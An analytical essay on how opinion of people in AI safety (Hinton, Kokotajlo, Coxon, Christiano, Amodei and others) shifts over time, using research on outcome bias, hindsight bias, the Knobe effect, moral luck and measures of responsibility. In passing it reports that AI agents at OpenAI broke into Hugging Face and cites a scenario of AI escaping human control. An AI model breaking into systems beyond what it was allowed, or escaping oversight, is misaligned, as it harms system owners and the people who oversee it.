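Hinton gave up little when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, had worked there for ten years and was ready to retire. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He then corrected the impression that he had left to attack Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. He had wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on his employer.

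In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work he had said he partly regretted. He explained then that he didn't feel guilty, as he would about something he had known was wrong. His regret was the kind you feel about a choice you would make again but which may end badly. He was in effect defending his decision to do the research, given what he knew at the time, while worrying about its consequences.

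People who worry about AI seldom hold Hinton's research against him, even though it advanced capabilities far more than anything by Yudkowsky or Christiano. Richard Ngo is not writing about Hinton in *What just happened?*, but he suggests a reason for this leniency. He judges alignment researchers more strictly than capabilities researchers because he thinks they consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of similar size, while he assumes that nearly all capabilities researchers follow money and power. By that standard, a scientist who never claimed to be making AI safe has broken no promise, and he starts to earn credit once he warns people.

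Meredith Whittaker, one of Hinton's sharpest critics, organised protests at Google before leaving in 2019. She complained that he had not stood up for colleagues who took real risks there. One of them was the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper. Hinton had said that concerns like Gebru's were less serious than the risk of machines taking over.

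### Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger financial risk. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept the shares because OpenAI backed down after the outcry that May. His refusal was still brave, since he could not have known that OpenAI would do so.

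His refusal also helped make the exit agreements public, which gave people a fact they could check. He also described what was happening inside the company. According to Fortune (2025), he said in August 2024 that OpenAI had lost nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term risks. In 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and escapes human control. It reached far more readers than most writing on the subject.

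Ngo puts Kokotajlo first in his short list of people who showed integrity by standing up to the powerful. Even people who think nobody should work at a frontier lab tend to speak well of Kokotajlo. One of them admitted that this was confusing, because the world seemed better off for his time at OpenAI. It helped that his job there was in governance and probably did little to speed up AI.

### Coxon

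Jacob Coxon had almost no public reputation before 8 September 2026. He was a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o and then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He switched to safety research a week before he quit. His resignation posts, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

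He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He said he no longer stood to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI but attacked it just as hard, which makes him more believable.

Coxon revealed very little new information. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. When he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, he was objecting to the race itself. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what researchers say in private.

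But his resignation did prompt people who still worked at the labs to speak. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, Free Press Journal reports. The public probably learned more from these statements than from the resignation, because Hubinger and Williams had jobs to protect.

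Opinions of Coxon vary by audience. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Amodei agreed with him more than he disagreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Senator Bernie Sanders cited him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Some enthusiasts for faster AI saw a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and AI safety people for advice. Safety organisations quickly spread his posts, which is evidence that they helped with publicity but not that there was a plot.

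Coxon also gets more credit for the September alarm than he could have earned alone. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Nearly all the published verdicts on Coxon date from his first days of fame, so it is too early to say whether his reputation will last.

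### The case against resigning in protest

That same week, a popular post on LessWrong urged worried lab employees not to resign. It advised them to refuse harmful work, or all work until the company stopped its training runs, and make the company fire them. The writer thought a firing would produce worse headlines than a resignation. Executives who present themselves as thoughtful would lose the trust of staff and investors if they fired a respected colleague for following their conscience, so they would probably negotiate. Staying would also keep the job from going to someone with fewer scruples. The writer also thought that refusing every day, at the risk of never working in the industry again, would be a more convincing sacrifice than resigning.

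Critics replied that a rich company could give the objector nothing important to do and wait for an unrelated mistake that would justify firing them. Someone who resigns can choose when to leave and how to explain it. Several people pointed to Coxon as proof that quitting works, though one noted that newspaper stories timed to a resignation take preparation, so an unplanned resignation might get much less attention.

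The critics' best point was that anyone can confirm that a person has left a company, but it is much harder to confirm that someone has stayed, refused certain tasks and argued with management. Employees can also easily persuade themselves that they are doing this when they are mostly doing their jobs. Still, one OpenAI researcher recalled deciding on the first day not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, and being able to do so because of a relaxed manager and an existing reputation in the field. Outsiders didn't know about this until the researcher mentioned it in a comment, and they don't know about most people who turn down lab jobs either.

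### Ideas that researchers kept to themselves

In the comments on *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit gives an example of restraint. He works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, which studies how systems made of many interacting agents behave. At the group's first retreat, in early 2023, its members discussed why language models were bad at long, independent tasks and how to fix this. One idea was to give a model space to think, as a person uses pen and paper. Another was the *harness*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out a task in steps. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to its theory.

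Both ideas later became central to AI products. But the Prague group's silence probably delayed them very little, because Google researchers had already published work on letting models reason in writing, and hobbyists were releasing simple agents by the spring of 2023. The group deserves credit more for its intention than for any effect it had.

Kulveit thinks that if ACS had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Another commenter found records of about $2 million in grants to it, and Kulveit explained that the difficulties dated mainly from 2023 to 2025 and that the group was now growing fairly fast. It might have struggled to raise money anyway, because theoretical work of this kind rarely attracts many funders.

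In 2018 MIRI adopted a formal policy of keeping new results private unless its researchers specifically decided to release them, because they feared that some results would speed up AI. Two years later MIRI said that its main line of private research had largely failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading or only hid work that nobody could have used.

Ngo also cites Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who knew more than a year before most of the field that language models do better when asked to reason step by step. As he understands it, she did not publicise this widely because she worried about accelerating AI. He remarks that the people who make such sacrifices are the outsiders with the fewest resources.

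That generalisation is doubtful, and Ngo's post contains a counterexample. He withdrew his charge against Amodei over the scaling laws paper after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had held it back for about six months and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. If a former OpenAI researcher could overlook restraint by one of the most closely watched people in AI, nobody is likely to notice similar restraint by a small group in Prague.

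### Kulveit's argument

Kulveit agrees with much of Ngo's criticism of the labs but thinks Ngo underestimates how hard it is to live by the alternative. When people don't take a step, they give up the money, fame and colleagues it would have brought, and they get almost no credit because nothing visible has happened.

Second, Kulveit argues that an even more far-sighted Kokotajlo would have seen what OpenAI was going to become and would never have joined. That version of him would have shown better judgment and at least as much integrity, but he would have struggled to get anyone's attention. The real Kokotajlo could warn the world partly because he was a former OpenAI researcher. Kulveit adds that this partly applies to Ngo, whom people read in part because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

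Ngo has accepted that his prestige and money from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him. He also thinks they credit him for the wrong decision. He left OpenAI mainly because the company had dissolved his team, and he could have stayed with less freedom. He believes he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020, which hardly anyone mentions. He had less money and prestige then, and he left to do conceptual research at Cambridge.

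One commenter told Kulveit that he could probably earn ten times his income in a capabilities job and had no trouble refusing, because he didn't want to help kill everyone. Kulveit believed him, and said he knew tens of people who could do the same. But he thinks most people in that position will come to believe the well-paid job is harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly choose money over survival, and that intelligent people will only produce cleverer justifications. If he is right, a community that gives no credit for refusing such jobs will lose most of the people who refuse them and will also reason worse about AI.

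### Replies to Kulveit

LessWrong's Oliver Habryka said that his circle does reward people who stay away from the labs. He was replying to a commenter who had offered Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician known for his work at MIRI on the theory of how agents reason, as an example of someone the community ignores. The commenter had found a great many talks and interviews with Ngo on YouTube, but only a couple of presentations by Garrabrant. Habryka answered that Garrabrant is very well respected in his circle, and that he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant than a former lab employee to a private event. He said that working at a lab, especially on capabilities, is "a pretty big hit to your reputation" there. A second person from the same circle agreed, and deliberately keeps a distance from anyone who joins a lab.

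These replies show that some people reward abstention, but with invitations and private respect. A third commenter distinguished this circle from the larger, more professional world of effective altruism, where lab employees seem to be the experts and have plenty of money. YouTube results are also weak evidence of neglect, because Garrabrant's work is very technical and some researchers turn down talks because they dislike giving them. Ngo says he trusts Garrabrant's judgment most in that branch of theory, so his peers have noticed him.

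Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Gwern never worked for a frontier lab, yet many people listen to them. They count against Kulveit less than they seem to, because they became known for their writing. Benjamin Hoffman, who argued in 2017 that OpenAI made humanity less safe, is a better test. Ngo first replied to Kulveit that the community had badly needed somebody to make such criticisms years earlier. He then acknowledged that Hoffman more or less was that person, and that the wider community had taken little notice of him. Jaan Tallinn gave money to some of Hoffman's collaborators in recognition of their work, but not to Hoffman.

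Ngo still thinks that groups which credit people for steps not taken will do better in the long run, even if they have to stay small. This may be true of a few dozen people who know one another well, but larger groups have to decide whose claims of restraint to believe. As one commenter observed, "Anyone can claim to have not done stuff." Outsiders usually cannot distinguish a researcher who refused to join a lab from one who could never have got the job. A commenter thought Anthropic's decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT might be among the most consequential in the history of AI safety, but could cite only Amodei's own account of it and wished that someone with less at stake would confirm it. Some people have proposed ways to reward restraint, but these would first require a way to verify it.

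### The missing comparison

A person's reputation can reverse only if people have already formed an opinion of them. Karnofsky, Altman, Christiano and Amodei each did something that people could date, praise and later regret praising. Someone who read about OpenAI in 2016 and decided not to apply has no such history. The record of public reversals therefore covers mainly people who acted visibly, and it mostly omits the people they should be compared with.

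People who kept out of the way are less visible, which distorts judgments in both directions. Anyone who looks only at the famous cases misses them, and may conclude that people who worry about AI nearly always end up accelerating it. Sam Marks of Anthropic describes the opposite error, in which people looking back on their own impact tend to favour action, especially action that brought them more power, because the effects of acting are easier to observe than the effects of not acting.

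Kokotajlo's career is particularly easy to misread as evidence that a worried person should join a lab, learn how it works and leave when it misbehaves. People who joined with the same intention and never left are much less visible. Ngo thinks that nearly all the value of his own and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with people whose aims conflicted with theirs. Neither had planned to learn this, and Ngo believes that most alignment researchers there became worse at it.

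A fair test would compare people who accepted offers from OpenAI or Anthropic with people who had similar worries about AI and declined. Nobody has compiled a list of these people. The labs have no reason to publish the names of those who turned them down, and most of those who did have never mentioned the offer.

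## Why judgements of the same person change

Most people who never joined a lab have no public reputation to lose. Opinion of the others usually changed for one main reason, and often a second contributed. The last column is for readers who want to judge the decision by what the person knew, or should have known, at the time.

| Person and act | How opinion moved | Main cause | Also at work | Reasonable for a careful judge? |
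|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early advocates, warning about AI | Some sceptics went from dismissal to credit | Later outcomes | Mixed: Dylan Matthews also changed what he counts as evidence | Yes, about their foresight |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor | Some allies came to blame him | Later outcomes | Mixed: a stricter standard for helping labs | Partly, since he already thought AI dangerous |
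| Holden Karnofsky, the 2017 grant | Critics in the safety community became harsher | Later outcomes | Mixed: complaints about his later conduct | Partly |
| Jaan Tallinn, investing in labs | He came to doubt the strategy himself | Later outcomes | Mixed: he gave more weight to proliferation | Yes, as a lesson for later investments |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, as a donor | Admiration turned to disgrace | New facts | Nothing much | Yes |
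| Sam Altman, leading OpenAI | The safety community lost trust in him | New facts | Mixed: new conduct | Yes |
| OpenAI's directors, dismissing Altman | Critics became more sympathetic to their reasons | New facts | Mixed: OpenAI's later conduct | Yes on their reasons, no on their methods |
| Paul Christiano, developing RLHF | Some alignment researchers came to regret it | Later outcomes | Mixed: a stricter standard for commercial work | Only slightly |
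| Paul Christiano, not criticising OpenAI while he worked there | Richard Ngo came to blame him | A changed standard | Mixed: later outcomes | Yes, if Ngo applies it to everyone |
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, founding Anthropic | Much of the safety community went from welcome to hostility | Later outcomes | Mixed: new conduct, a changed standard and new audiences | Partly |
| Dario Amodei, urging caution | David Sacks attacked him in 2025; Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him in 2026 | A different audience | Mixed: faster progress in AI | There is no reversal to judge |

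Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon are missing because no audience has clearly reversed its verdict on them.

New facts about what someone did are the safest reason to change one's mind about them. Bankman-Fried's admirers did not know that he was spending his customers' money, and they had good reason to stop admiring him when they found out. Changing the standard can also be reasonable, if the person judging can explain the new standard and applies it to everyone equally. Ngo does this better than most, because he condemns his own silence at OpenAI as well as Christiano's.

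Later outcomes are the main cause in six of the eleven rows, and they are the hardest to assess because a bad result can come from a bad decision or from bad luck. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people tell the two apart.

### Rating a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people can ignore an outcome that gives them no new information. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The man recovered in one version of the case and died in another. The students, who were reminded to judge the thinking behind the decision, rated it from 3 (clearly correct) to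 −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

The students knew everything the physician knew, so the result of the operation should not have affected their ratings. But their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. The students saw both versions of each case, some way apart, and rated them the same in 46 per cent of the comparisons, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

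In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, which is closer to ordinary life, where a decision has only one result. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

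Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Aiyer and colleagues got 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, and they calculate 0.90 for all the original cases together. The designs differ too much for a close comparison, but the effect is clear and not small.

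The death lowered people's approval of the physician, but the fatal operation still got an average rating slightly above zero, so people did not, on average, condemn the physician. An effect of this size could weaken people's praise for a funder or founder, but a full reversal would probably need another cause.

Most people in the replication also saw nothing wrong with using the result. When asked whether they should take it into account, participants averaged more than 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 said they should not, and even they rated successes higher (d = 0.64), though the estimate is rough because the group is so small. So someone who judges Karnofsky's grant by what became of OpenAI may be applying a standard they would defend. Calling it a bias won't persuade them, because they disagree with the critic about what makes a decision good.

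Baron and Hershey suggest that the result of a decision draws attention to the arguments on one side of it. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death seems a stronger objection to operating than it did before. Altman's return in 2023 made people think harder about how little a board seat guarantees, although anyone could have made that argument in 2017.

They also found that people rate a gamble more highly when the rejected option turns out badly. If this carries over to companies, the lapses of a lab like xAI make the 2021 founding of Anthropic look wiser, even though xAI did not exist then.

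### Remembering the past as predictable

Outcome bias occurs when a result changes how people rate a decision, even though they know what the odds were. The result can also change what people think the odds were, which is called hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe an "inability to recapture the feeling of uncertainty that preceded an event".

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, with about 370 students at two Israeli universities. Some read about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with one of the endings added as fact, though for most of them it was false. Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot and two clinical cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who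 had been told an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a further experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the gap shrank only to 9.2 points.

Replications have had mixed results. The academic network FORRT tracks replications, and its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants and a d of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its title is so similar to that of Seda and colleagues' paper that it may be the same study.

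The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39. Effects were larger for almanac questions than for real events, and larger for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Reputations in AI safety depend on real events that people care about a great deal, so the average may overstate the effect there. But studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects.

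Fischhoff found that reading that something had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds. Suppose an observer in 2017 would have given a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI's directors would one day lose a fight with its chief executive. Doubling those odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2 raises the chance to 33 per cent. The observer would now unfairly blame the funder for missing a one-in-three danger that had looked like one in five, but would still be far from thinking that the failure was obvious.

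Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Compared with students who did not know the ending, those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, and those who read that the Gurkas had won gave it slightly less. Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure of Karnofsky's ties to its technical advisers may have come to seem more relevant in the same way.

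Objections with a known date, such as Scott Alexander's and Benjamin Hoffman's to OpenAI, help because they show what the writers thought at the time. But critics who search old posts for a correct warning already know which warnings to look for, so a fair search would also count the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

Much of the blame in AI safety is for acceleration that nobody wanted. An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), bears on this. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much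 profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little.

Eighty-two per cent of those who read about harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result with 42 other people and a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers. Participants in the two experiments gave average ratings of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise on a scale from 0 to 6.

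The Knobe effect has held up unusually well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* reports that a large replication project in 2018 found an effect size of d = 1.75, against 1.45 in the original study. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent called the help intentional. Blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44 on a scale from 1 to 6.

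If people judge AI researchers in the same way, someone who expects their safety work to speed up AI and does it anyway will get nearly as much blame as if that were their aim, but little credit for good side effects. ChatGPT, for instance, alerted governments and the public to how fast AI was improving. Christiano considers getting this kind of warning earlier a benefit of RLHF, but hardly anyone praises him for it.

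Saying "I didn't mean to" would help only somewhat. Even among the Germans who thought the chairman had not acted intentionally, blame for harm averaged 3.70 and praise for help 2.32. The effect was also stronger among managers and weaker among first-generation immigrants and people with a religious affiliation. Different audiences could therefore react differently to the same side effect, though the study did not include questions about AI.

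Knobe's chairman is unlike most people in AI safety because he says he doesn't care about the harm. Christiano cared enough about acceleration to write a long essay about it. Open Philanthropy did not discuss acceleration when it announced the OpenAI grant, so critics can accuse it of overlooking the danger but not of knowingly accepting it. Going by the experiment, people who clearly foresaw the acceleration and seemed indifferent to it should get the most blame.

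It also cannot explain the leniency towards Hinton, whose research was meant to make AI more capable. A better explanation is that he never promised safety. People also don't always hold others more responsible for bad results. In the heart-operation study, Aiyer and colleagues found that participants held the decision-maker slightly more responsible after a success. The pattern may differ there because the aim was to cure the patient.

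### Moral luck

So far we have assumed that a careful judge should ignore luck. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel questioned this in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*.

Nagel points out that we seldom follow a principle most of us accept, that we should blame people only for what they can control. If two equally drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement and only one hits a pedestrian, we blame that driver far more, though the only difference is where a stranger happened to be walking. Nagel thought we could not simply correct this, because luck also affects which situations people face and what sort of people they are, so setting aside everything it affects may leave nothing to judge. Someone who became a collaborator in Nazi Germany might have led a harmless life if he had emigrated in 1930. Likewise, a researcher who never had an offer from OpenAI never had to refuse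 one.

Williams was more interested in how people judge themselves. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Only success could justify the choice to the painter, and even success would not oblige his family to forgive him. He cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Williams thought the kind of failure matters. If the painter turns out to have no great talent, his project was a mistake, but if an injury on the journey stops him from painting, he never finds out whether it was.

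The founders of Anthropic made a similar bet. They accepted that they might make a dangerous race worse because they hoped to show how to build AI safely. On Williams's view, they would have been wrong if their methods failed to control powerful AI, but if an earthquake destroyed the company, whether they were right would remain an open question. Even if they succeed, people who never agreed to bear the risk may still have a complaint. Williams's view seems to fit their position better than judging the decision only by what was known at the time, because they were betting partly on their own ability and character, which nobody could fully assess in 2021.

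Norvin Richards and other philosophers reply that results matter only as evidence. An accident is a clue to how carelessly someone drove, which we rarely know. If we could see equally well how both of Nagel's drivers drove, we would realise that they deserve the same blame. On this view, we blame the unlucky one more because we use the accident as a rough sign of carelessness. Baron and Hershey similarly think it generally makes sense to punish worse results more severely, because it is hard to know what the person knew and a worse result is a clue to negligence.

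In 2019 the philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery showed people a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, and the great majority thought the two equally blameworthy. When each participant saw only one of them, the unlucky agent got more blame because participants thought the harm had been more probable, and the agent therefore more negligent. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń found the same chain of judgements in ten further experiments with 2,043 people, published in 2023.

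This partly supports the reply, because most people don't hold luck against anyone when they can see that it was luck. But it also shows that the rough method goes wrong. The participants who saw only the unlucky agent had no good reason to think the harm had been more likely. If they were using the result as evidence of carelessness, as the reply assumes, they took far too much from it.

This doesn't fully explain the heart operation case, where everyone was told that the risk of death was 8 per cent and the result still affected the ratings. Perhaps some participants didn't believe the figure, or perhaps a bad result also directly lowers people's opinion of a decision. Legal training doesn't necessarily prevent this either. *Not as Bad as Painted* discusses a 2017 study by Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde in which legal experts judged very bad side effects more intentional than somewhat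 bad ones. It suggests that this may be a form of Knobe's effect, which would be less troubling for the law.

Anyone can compare two possible outcomes of a real decision, as Buck Shlegeris did for the OpenAI grant by imagining that Altman had stayed out in November 2023. Someone who would have praised the grant then is rating the outcome of a boardroom fight that happened six years after the grant.

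### When a result is evidence about a decision

A result is evidence of a bad decision only when it was likelier under a bad decision than under a good one. If it was equally likely under both, the judge should not change their opinion at all. The odds that a decision was bad change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(result | bad decision) / P(result | good decision)

Suppose a funder buys a board seat at a lab to influence it. An outsider cannot see how carefully the funder made this decision, and initially puts the chance that it was careless at 30 per cent. Suppose too that such seats fail to bring lasting influence after 80 per cent of careless decisions and 50 per cent of careful ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

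The seat then fails to bring lasting influence. Of 100 such funders, 30 were careless and 24 of those failed, while 70 were careful and 35 of those failed. Since 24 of the 59 failures were careless, the outsider should raise the estimated chance of carelessness from 30 to 41 per cent. If the seat had brought lasting influence, the chance would have fallen to 6/41, or 15 per cent. Even after the failure, the funder is more likely to have been careful than careless.

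In a field where careful decisions often fail, one failure can only be weak evidence of carelessness. Even if every careless decision in the example had failed, the chance of carelessness would rise only to 30/65, or 46 per cent. Influencing an AI lab from outside is probably this kind of field. Several failures by the same person would be stronger evidence. With the original numbers, a second failure of the same kind would raise the chance of carelessness to 52 per cent, provided the two had separate causes. But one person's failures in AI safety seldom have separate causes, because the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT affected nearly every bet people in the field had made.

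This assumes that the judge lacks information the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey gave their participants all of that information, so any effect of the result counted as bias. The result should matter much less when the reasons for a decision are fully public. Open Philanthropy published a detailed case for its grant, and Christiano explained in advance why he was working on RLHF, so critics can judge their arguments directly. People who publish their reasons should not get more blame than people who hide them just because they give critics more to criticise.

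The same test applies to some of the other cases. Anthropic's shares would have risen just as much whether Bankman-Fried bought them with his own money or his customers', so the rise is no evidence that he was honest. Matthews's change of mind is reasonable because he was assessing forecasts, which can be tested directly against what happens. One correct forecast may be luck, but he could point to several.

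People can also learn from a result what to do next, even if it doesn't show that anyone was careless. If you draw cards from an unfamiliar deck and most of them are red, you should expect more red, but you weren't wrong not to know this before the first draw. Tallinn found that a well-meaning shareholder has little say in what a lab does. An investor who makes the same bet in 2026 can learn from his experience, and so deserves less sympathy if the bet fails.

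### What short stories leave out

Most of the evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes judging a stranger in a made-up story. The people who judge Christiano or Amodei are often friends, former colleagues, employees or rivals, and some of them made the same choices. Self-interest could make a result affect their judgement more or less, and the experiments don't show which.

The experiments also mostly compare separate groups at one moment, whereas reputations take years to reverse. During that time, people argue with one another and put their opinions in writing. Someone who praised Anthropic publicly in 2021 has a reason to keep praising it, and people may find it easier to change their minds once a few respected people have done so. Participants who fill in an online questionnaire alone face neither pressure.

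Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included people who did not know how the operation had ended, so their results cannot show whether success made the decision look better than it was or failure made it look worse. For Anthropic, this means that the praise in the early years could be the distorted judgment as easily as the blame in 2026, especially as early praise often comes before anything has had time to go wrong.

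The race to build powerful AI doesn't have a definite result yet, so Anthropic's critics and admirers are both reacting to interim results, such as its growth and its influence on other labs' policies. If its methods eventually keep a superintelligent AI under control, or fail to, almost everyone will again revise their opinion of the decision to found Anthropic.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that experienced people overreact to results. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative. Coaches have a lot at stake and get plenty of practice, so this is a fairly demanding test. But they learn the result within hours and play again within days, while a funder or founder may wait ten years for a result and never face the same decision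 again.

A better test for AI safety would be to ask the same people the same question before and after a major event. A natural starting point would be the LessWrong vote of spring 2024 on whether Anthropic's effect on the world had been positive in expectation. Someone could repeat it with the same voters, count how many had changed their minds and ask them why, but nobody seems to have done so.

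## How much of an outcome one person can be credited with

Even after setting luck aside, we have to decide how much of an outcome to credit to one person. Most of the reversals rest on the claim that someone accelerated the race to build powerful AI. To show this, a critic needs evidence linking the person's act to the outcome, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a reason to think the time gained or lost mattered. Critics often have good evidence of the link but little support for the other two.

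Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind is a good example. *What just happened?* says DeepMind had paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need a body, if only in a simulated world. Irving knew that OpenAI had already built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to catch up, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind".

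So Irving's influence on DeepMind is fairly clear. But OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, which would soon have given DeepMind another reason to build such models, and this account doesn't show whether Irving saved it a few months or more than a year. It is also unclear whether saving that time did any harm. Ngo recalls people arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning. If they were right, Irving may have helped. Ngo himself thinks language models were the main bottleneck in AI, so speeding them up advanced capabilities very directly.

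### Three founders and one race

Suppose three founders each open a lab, and any one of the labs would have been enough to start a race. Under a simple counterfactual test, a founder is responsible only if the race would not have happened without them. Either of the other two labs would still have started it, so each founder gets zero responsibility for a race that the three plainly caused. This is *overdetermination*, in which each of several causes was enough to bring about the outcome.

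In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that avoids this result. They define a person's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Each founder becomes decisive only if the other two stay out, so k is 2 and each founder's degree of responsibility is one third.

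The *Shapley value*, which economists use to divide the gains from cooperation, gives the same answer through a different calculation. It averages what each person adds on joining, across every order in which the people could have joined. Three founders can join in six orders. Whoever joins first adds the whole race, and the others add nothing. Each founder comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the credit.

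The two measures differ in other cases. Chockler and Halpern discuss a candidate who wins a vote by 11 to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Under the Shapley value, credit goes to the sixth voter to join, who turns a minority into a majority. Each voter is sixth in one eleventh of the possible orders, and so gets 1/11.

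| Case | Simple counterfactual | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three founders, any one enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three founders, all three needed | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Vote won 11–0, each supporter | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Vote won 6–5, each supporter | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

Shapley values always add up to the whole outcome, so they suit someone who wants to divide the credit. But they are the same whether the founders were all needed or each was enough alone. Degrees of responsibility differ between those two cases because they measure how close each person came to being decisive, but they have no fixed total, and in the 11–0 vote they add up to 11/6.

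Ordinary judgements of responsibility seem closer to Chockler and Halpern's measure than to the simple counterfactual. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure better predicted how much responsibility participants gave each player than did the simple counterfactual or a rule based on how far off each player's count was. A counting game has clear rules and a known score, so this is only modest evidence about how people judge a career.

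All the figures in the table concern whether the race happens, but acceleration concerns how much sooner it happens. Suppose the three founders open their labs in years 0, 2 and 6, and that without any of them the race would have begun in year 10. If only the first founder were absent, it would have begun in year 2. The simple counterfactual therefore attributes two years of acceleration to the first founder and none to the others, leaving eight of the ten years unattributed. The Shapley value divides all ten, giving the founders about 5.3, 3.3 and 1.3 years. But this attributes 1.3 years of acceleration to the third founder, even though the race was already six years old when the third lab opened.

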